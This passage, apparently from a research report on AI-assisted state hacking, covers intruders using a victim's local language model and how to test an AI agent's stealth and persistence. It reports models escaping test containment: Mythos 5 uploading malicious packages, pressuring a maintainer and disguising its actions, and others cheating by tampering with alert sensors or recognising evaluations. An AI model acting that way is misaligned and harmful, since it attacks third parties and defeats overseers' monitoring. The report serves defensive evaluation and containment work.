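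Officials have made more dramatic claims to *The New York Times* and other outlets. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) relays the newspaper's report of 4 December, in which officials were "quite confident" that China-linked hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse open sources. Officials and outside experts also thought such hackers had probably used the AI tool ARTEX against the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database for police forces.

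| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Hackers used AI frameworks in incidents at federal civilian agencies and infrastructure organisations | CISA, publicly |
| Hackers have used AI against government and law enforcement since at least October | The FBI, publicly, as Skinner reports |
| The Agriculture Department had a cybersecurity incident | The department itself |
| Hackers broke into an intelligence system that the CIA uses | Unnamed officials |
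| The hackers used ARTEX there, at the crime database and at the Agriculture Department | Unnamed officials and outside experts |
| China-linked hackers were responsible | Unnamed officials, with most confidence about the intelligence system |

The public statements make the anonymous claims more plausible by establishing that such tools had been used against federal agencies. They don't confirm that ARTEX was the tool in any particular breach or that China was responsible. Microsoft found that Salt Typhoon uses ARTEX, but that doesn't establish China's responsibility either, since anyone can download the framework and criminals have used it against South Korean banks.

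The severity of the breaches is also unclear. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026), an entry in an incident database, notes that classified systems were reportedly unaffected and that nobody had established what, if anything, the hackers took.

Officials told the *Times* that AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. They have not said publicly how long the hackers were inside. An unclassified intelligence system would be worth revisiting quietly for years, but there is no public evidence that the hackers planned to do this, and the reports exposed them within months of ARTEX's release.

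CISA's mention of critical infrastructure is more relevant to Volt Typhoon than the famous names are, because it means attackers have already used AI agents against the kind of organisation the group targets. CISA didn't say whether those attackers worked for a state or whether any of them reached operational technology (OT).

### Using the victim's own language model

All these operators brought their own AI or connected to it over the internet. An intruder could instead use a language model already installed on the victim's systems, which would extend living off the land to AI. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic demonstration of this built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

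The scenario starts after an intruder has taken over a user's account. A small script looks for a language model on the computer and prompts it to write the missing parts of a malicious program. The script contains descriptions of those parts but not their code. It checks the model's output for errors and runs the finished program. In the demonstration, a small version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to find and delete files from a dataset meant for training another AI model, and to run again whenever the computer restarted. None of this required contact with an outside service.

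Antivirus software would have trouble matching the harmful code to a known signature, because the code doesn't exist until the model writes it and may differ each time. But the intruder still has to bring in the script, which could have a signature, so this isn't strictly living off the land. Oesch and colleagues didn't test the program against antivirus or EDR software. They also knew which model would be on the machine, whereas a real intruder would have to use whatever was there, and some models refuse such requests more often than others.

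The model's part was also modest. It wrote a few simple functions that any programmer could write, and did not judge what would look normal on that network. The demonstration therefore shows that an intruder can borrow a model to produce code, but not that the model can help the intruder stay hidden.

In August 2025, hackers tampered with Nx, a popular package for software developers, so that it used AI coding assistants already on developers' computers to search for passwords and keys. That November, Google described the same technique in a credential stealer it calls QUIETVAULT. Neither case has been publicly tied to a state. In both, the assistant was on the victim's machine but the model normally ran on a provider's servers, so the provider could have had a record of the requests. If a model runs entirely on the victim's computer, only the victim could have such a record.

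Oesch and colleagues recommend that organisations log and filter requests to their models and restrict the tools a model can use. These controls will matter more as companies give AI assistants access to mail, files and administrative tools. An intruder who took over such an assistant could ask it who manages a server and when, and might learn what normal activity looks like without exploring the network.

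### Is Volt Typhoon using AI?

No public evidence shows Volt Typhoon using AI in its intrusions. The group isn't among the six that Microsoft lists as ARTEX users, and the published investigations of its methods describe people typing commands. Speed alone is poor evidence of AI. Volt Typhoon's operators can rebuild a relay chain in under two minutes, but good scripts and a prepared list of devices would be enough for that. Other Chinese hackers had automated much of their search for targets with conventional scanners years earlier.

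This absence is weak evidence, because each provider can see only how its own models are used. Anthropic could report GTG-1002 because the group used Claude. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider would have had a record, and if it had used a Chinese company's online service, that company would have had little reason to publish its records.

Investigators examining a victim's network may recover a command from a log, but it looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. If the operators used a model on their own machines to study stolen files, it would leave no trace on the victim's network. Public cases of AI use are therefore heavily skewed towards operators who used an American company's model or an easily detected framework, and a group as careful as Volt Typhoon has good reasons to avoid both.

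Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks the group is as likely to use AI as not, and that if it did, there is a 10% chance the public would have heard by now. Hearing nothing should then lower their estimate that the group uses AI only from 50% to about 47%. If the chance of hearing were 80%, hearing nothing should lower it to about 17%. The 10% figure seems closer to the truth for an operator who uses AI to study stolen material, and the 80% figure for one who uses it to attack hundreds of networks in a month.

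## How could stealth and long persistence be tested?

Testers could put an AI agent in a simulated network with realistic staff, working defences and a calendar, and score it on whether it keeps its access without anyone noticing. Most of the methods already exist. The harder problems are simulating years of activity in a short test and making sure an agent told to stay hidden can't reach real networks.

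### The network and its defenders

An agent can't blend in on a network without normal activity, which was a weakness of StealthCup. The test network needs simulated employees who log in, open files and forget passwords, and administrators with their own habits. Testers can replay activity recorded on real networks, with the names removed, or have language models play the staff. Replayed activity is more realistic, but only staff played by language models can react when an intruder changes something. Their habits may be unusually easy for another language model to predict, though.

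To test whether an agent adapts its tradecraft to its environment, evaluators could build two networks that run the same software but have different administrative habits. For example, administrators might use Remote Desktop to reach the billing server every day in one network and never in the other. An agent that opens the same Remote Desktop session in both has not adapted to either, even if nobody catches it.

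Each network should be tested with several levels of defence, from logs that nobody reads, to one administrator who checks alerts for an hour a day, to a full security team. The weakest level matters because some of Volt Typhoon's known victims had similar defences. Human responders should also be allowed to watch the agent quietly for a while, as officials did at Littleton, instead of locking it out at once.

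StealthCup let its human teams see the alerts they triggered, partly so that they would use the limited time well. Showing alerts suits a test of the most an agent can do, but testers should hide them to find out how the agent would perform in a real network. Running the test both ways would show how much the agent depends on feedback.

The network also has to change for reasons unrelated to the intruder. For example, passwords might expire, a patch might close the original way in, or an administrator might be replaced by someone who works different hours. The timing of these changes should vary between runs so that agents can't learn it. Kern and colleagues changed host names, services and credentials whenever a StealthCup team started again, but kept the possible attack paths the same so that results stayed comparable. A longer test could do the same.

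### Fitting five years into a week

In the earlier example of quarterly visits, the operator was connected for only 80 hours in five years, and those hours would have to run in full. Between visits, testers can move the clock forward, generate three months of ordinary logs and apply any changes from that period. If simulating a day takes two minutes, five years take about 61 hours, and adding the 80 connected hours brings the whole run to about six days. Labs already run agents for long stretches. The test runs involved in four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 each included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

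The agent should choose when to come back, perhaps by naming a date at the end of each session, and the test's clock would then jump to that date. Choosing the next morning when it already has what it needs would show poor restraint, but if it waits two years, its passwords may no longer work.

Compressing five years into six days makes the defenders unrealistic. They don't change jobs or forget an odd login from simulated months earlier, so they may be too good at connecting one visit by the intruder with another. Testers can partly correct for this by rotating the defenders and limiting how many alerts they may open. They can't easily reproduce the unexpected events of a real company, such as a merger or the loss of a server in a flood. Over five real years, the operator would also probably replace the model with a better one.

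Testers can use fewer resources by saving a copy of the network and the agent's notes once the agent has established itself, then running several futures from that point. For example, every password might change in one future, while the company replaces its VPN gateway in another. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used a related method at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They took a summary of a model's earlier work from just before a key action, edited the facts in it and let the model continue, with a simulator generating the responses to its commands. This showed how added information changed what the model did. However, futures that start from the same saved copy don't give independent results. Five intrusions with six futures each give 30 results, but if one intrusion got off to a lucky start, that luck affects six of them.

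Extrapolating from a short test takes even fewer resources but is much less reliable. Suppose an agent keeps its access through 57 of 60 simulated quarters, or 95%. If the risk of losing access stayed constant, the agent would keep it for five years about 36% of the time. But 57 out of 60 is also consistent with a true quarterly rate of 90% or 98%, which would put the five-year figure at 12% or 67%.

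### What to measure

| Measure | How to score it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Completion without detection | Share of all runs in which the agent reaches its goal and no defender recognises an intrusion | Weak defenders make any agent look stealthy |
| Alerts per objective | Alerts the agent caused, divided by goals it reached | Detection products use different scales |
| Time to discovery | Simulated days from first access to the first correct report | Undiscovered runs have no discovery time |
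| Access surviving a change | Share of changes after which the agent can still get in without a new break-in | An agent may survive by luck, with no spare route |
| Attribution evidence | How well investigators with full logs can tell which intrusions the same agent carried out | Similar targets can look like similar operators |

Stealth tests need to weight alerts by how reliably they indicate a real compromise. Kern and colleagues found that low-severity alerts from one open-source product were often unrelated to a real compromise, while those from the commercial EDR often were related, so they adjusted the penalties for each product. They did not measure time to detection because that would have required logging software on participants' own machines, which they feared would discourage people from taking part. Testers of AI agents can record every action without this problem.

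Like published dwell times, an average time to discovery can mislead because it leaves out intrusions that were never discovered. Suppose defenders discover three of ten intrusions, on days 10, 20 and 60 of a 90-day test. The average for those three is 30 days, even though the agent usually stayed hidden for the whole test. It would be better to report that 70% of the intrusions were still undiscovered on day 90.

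To measure attribution, testers could show investigators pairs of intrusions at different victims and ask whether the same agent carried out both. If half the pairs match, guessing would score about 50%. Some pairs should involve the same model working for two different operators, to check whether investigators are recognising only the model.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, two agents each make ten runs.

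| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 9 | 4 |
| Finished, but noticed | 8 | 1 |
| Finished unnoticed | 1 | 3 |

Agent A leads nine to four on completion, but agent B leads three to one on undetected completion. A ransomware crew might prefer A, while an operator preparing for war would prefer B.

Testers should also record whether anyone noticed the failed runs. If nobody noticed B's six failures, an operator could keep trying, and B would have about a 75% chance of finishing a run unnoticed before being caught, assuming independent attempts. A's chance would be 11% if its one failure also went unnoticed. If defenders noticed all six of B's failures, B's chance would be only 30%.

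Ten runs are too few to show that B is stealthier. If the two agents were equally good, four undetected completions would still split at least as unevenly as three to one about 58% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a true rate of 10% from one of 30% takes about 60 runs per agent. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that repeats a test only until the result is precise enough, which could reduce the number of runs needed.

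### Would the results hold outside the test?

A score of 30% could be alarming or unimpressive, depending on how well skilled people do against the same defenders. A human baseline is expensive, though. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's findings, estimates that the company-network range The Last Ones takes about 20 hours of human work. At the salary in Google DeepMind's survey of attack costs, ten attempts would cost about $50,000, and a test with simulated years would take much longer. Running the test as a competition, as Kern and colleagues did, is probably a more practical way to recruit people.

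A more awkward problem is that models can recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it recognised the simulation so often that they didn't trust the results. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models partly because it was more aware that it might be under evaluation. The clues that reveal a test are difficult to remove. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), it identified the institute by name despite countermeasures.

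Whether a model recognizes the simulation matters somewhat less in a test of what it can do when told to hide, because it can still try its best. But it may hold back, or take less care because nothing is at stake. To check for this, testers could tell the agent in half the runs that the network is simulated. If the scores barely differ between the two halves, recognition probably isn't affecting them, unless the agent had already worked this out in the runs where it wasn't told.

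Agents may also cheat. AISI reports finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In a stealth test, an agent could get a perfect score by interfering with the sensors that count the alerts it triggers. Volt Typhoon sometimes clears victims' logs, so a realistic test should let agents do the same, but scoring has to use a second set of records that the agent can't reach.

Testers can also check how well scores for separate abilities predict success in whole intrusions. If an agent succeeds at each of four parts 90% of the time, and the parts are independent, it should complete about 66% of full runs. A success rate of only 40% would show that the parts are not independent, and a few dozen full runs would be enough to detect a gap that large. Until someone makes this comparison, testers have no good basis for multiplying the separate scores to forecast overall success.

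### Keeping the agent inside

In 2026, models broke into real systems during tests that accidentally gave them internet access, and attacked real people in a test where the access was deliberate. In the four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September, Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left access open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic missed another incident, from January, in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August.

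AISI had deliberately given its tests internet access so that models would have the resources of a human attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, without being told to hide. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July.

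Instructions alone would not have contained these models. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the AISI incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm regardless of how the models behave. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

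Monitoring has to track the agent's actions, because its explanations can mislead. Anthropic found in tests that monitors reading a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its newer live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably.

A further risk of a persistence test is that the agent, told to keep access and avoid notice, might do both on the testers' own computers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. The instructions should therefore state that the agent may hide from the simulated security team but not from the testers, since hiding from the testers would be an incident under that definition.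 CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the same US guidance advises testers to search their environments for ways an agent might persist or communicate in secret. Destroying the whole range after a persistence test and rebuilding it from a clean copy would be safer still.

The agent also needs a permitted way to succeed and a way to give up. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules, but the agent also broke the rules in runs without that fault. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

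According to The Next Web (2026), some specialists want to give test environments controlled internet access because a realistic threat has it. That seems unnecessary for this kind of test, since testers can build the relays, edge devices and public websites inside the range. But as labs build more convincing replicas, it becomes more reasonable for a model to mistake the real internet for a full copy. One of Anthropic's research models made this mistake after spending a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real. The barrier between the range and the internet therefore has to work whatever the model concludes.

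Improving containment need not stop testing for long. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Its update of 1 October 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, reports that most evaluation work could resume after AISI had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests.

### What should stay unpublished

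Testers should publish the scores, the number of runs, the strength of the defence and an outline of the test design. They should hold back anything that would work as instructions, such as transcripts of an agent hiding successfully, the prompts and software that made it stealthier, and unfixed gaps in named detection products. The test networks should also stay private, or later models may learn them in training.

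Deciding what to do with the raw evidence is harder. Kern and colleagues released StealthCup's alerts, logs, recorded traffic and attackers' reports so that others could improve their detectors. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI incident. Both decisions seem right, because StealthCup relied largely on known weaknesses and Mythos 5 did not try to conceal what it had done. A record of an agent staying hidden for five simulated years would be more useful to both defenders and hackers.

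Limited sharing would provide much of the benefit. For the July incident, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers read the full transcripts and a larger group read redacted ones. AISI is also giving METR, an independent evaluator, access for its own review. Testers could give detection companies similar access to the traces their products missed.

### Cheaper substitutes

A full test would be expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that each run needs one defender for 80 hours at $100 an hour and $4,000 of model use, for a total of $12,000. Comparing two agents over 60 runs each would then cost about $1.4 million, excluding the network and a human baseline. A large lab can afford this occasionally, but most universities can't. Cutting the agent's computing budget is a poor way to save money, because AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear.

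Simpler tests could each measure a single ability. Testers could ask an agent to predict which of 100 actions will raise an alert, then carry out the actions in a small laboratory and check. They could also give it a month of login records and ask which sessions the administrators would find odd. Neither test needs a live defender, so testers could run both on every new model. They could then reserve the full test for models whose scores had jumped, and its results would show which of the simpler tests were useful.

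Expert judgement is even cheaper and can address questions that a cyber range can't, such as whether a state would trust an AI agent with access it had spent years building. But experts have no public example of an AI system staying hidden for years, so their estimates are probably most useful for choosing which abilities to test and how much weight to give each.

### Using the results in safety frameworks

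AI labs' safety frameworks set capability levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical cybersecurity capability" threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, cited preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might meet this threshold, and OpenAI later placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. A stealth test therefore couldn't raise this model's cybersecurity level any further, but it could help decide which safeguards matter most. For example, if the model hides well only when an expert directs it, controls on who can use it without cyber safeguards matter more.

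For models below the threshold, a stealth score should be able to raise the assessed risk but not lower it, because an experienced operator can compensate for a model acting too quickly. If a model often completes its task undetected against a full security team, that would be a reason to treat it as more dangerous than its exploit scores alone would imply.

The lab should also set the trigger before it sees any results, because a number chosen afterwards is likely to be one that suits the lab. For example, it might promise stronger safeguards if a model given only a goal and an instruction to stay hidden keeps its access through three changes in a well-defended network at least half as often as an experienced human team. The choice of half is arbitrary. With few runs, the lab should compare the trigger with the top of the plausible range for the model's true success rate. Agent B's three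 successes in ten are consistent with a true rate as high as 65%, so they wouldn't show that its rate was below a trigger of 50%.

A separate trigger could cover the help the model gives people. The lab could have junior security staff attempt the test with the model, and treat it as a serious warning if they did as well as experienced staff working without the model.
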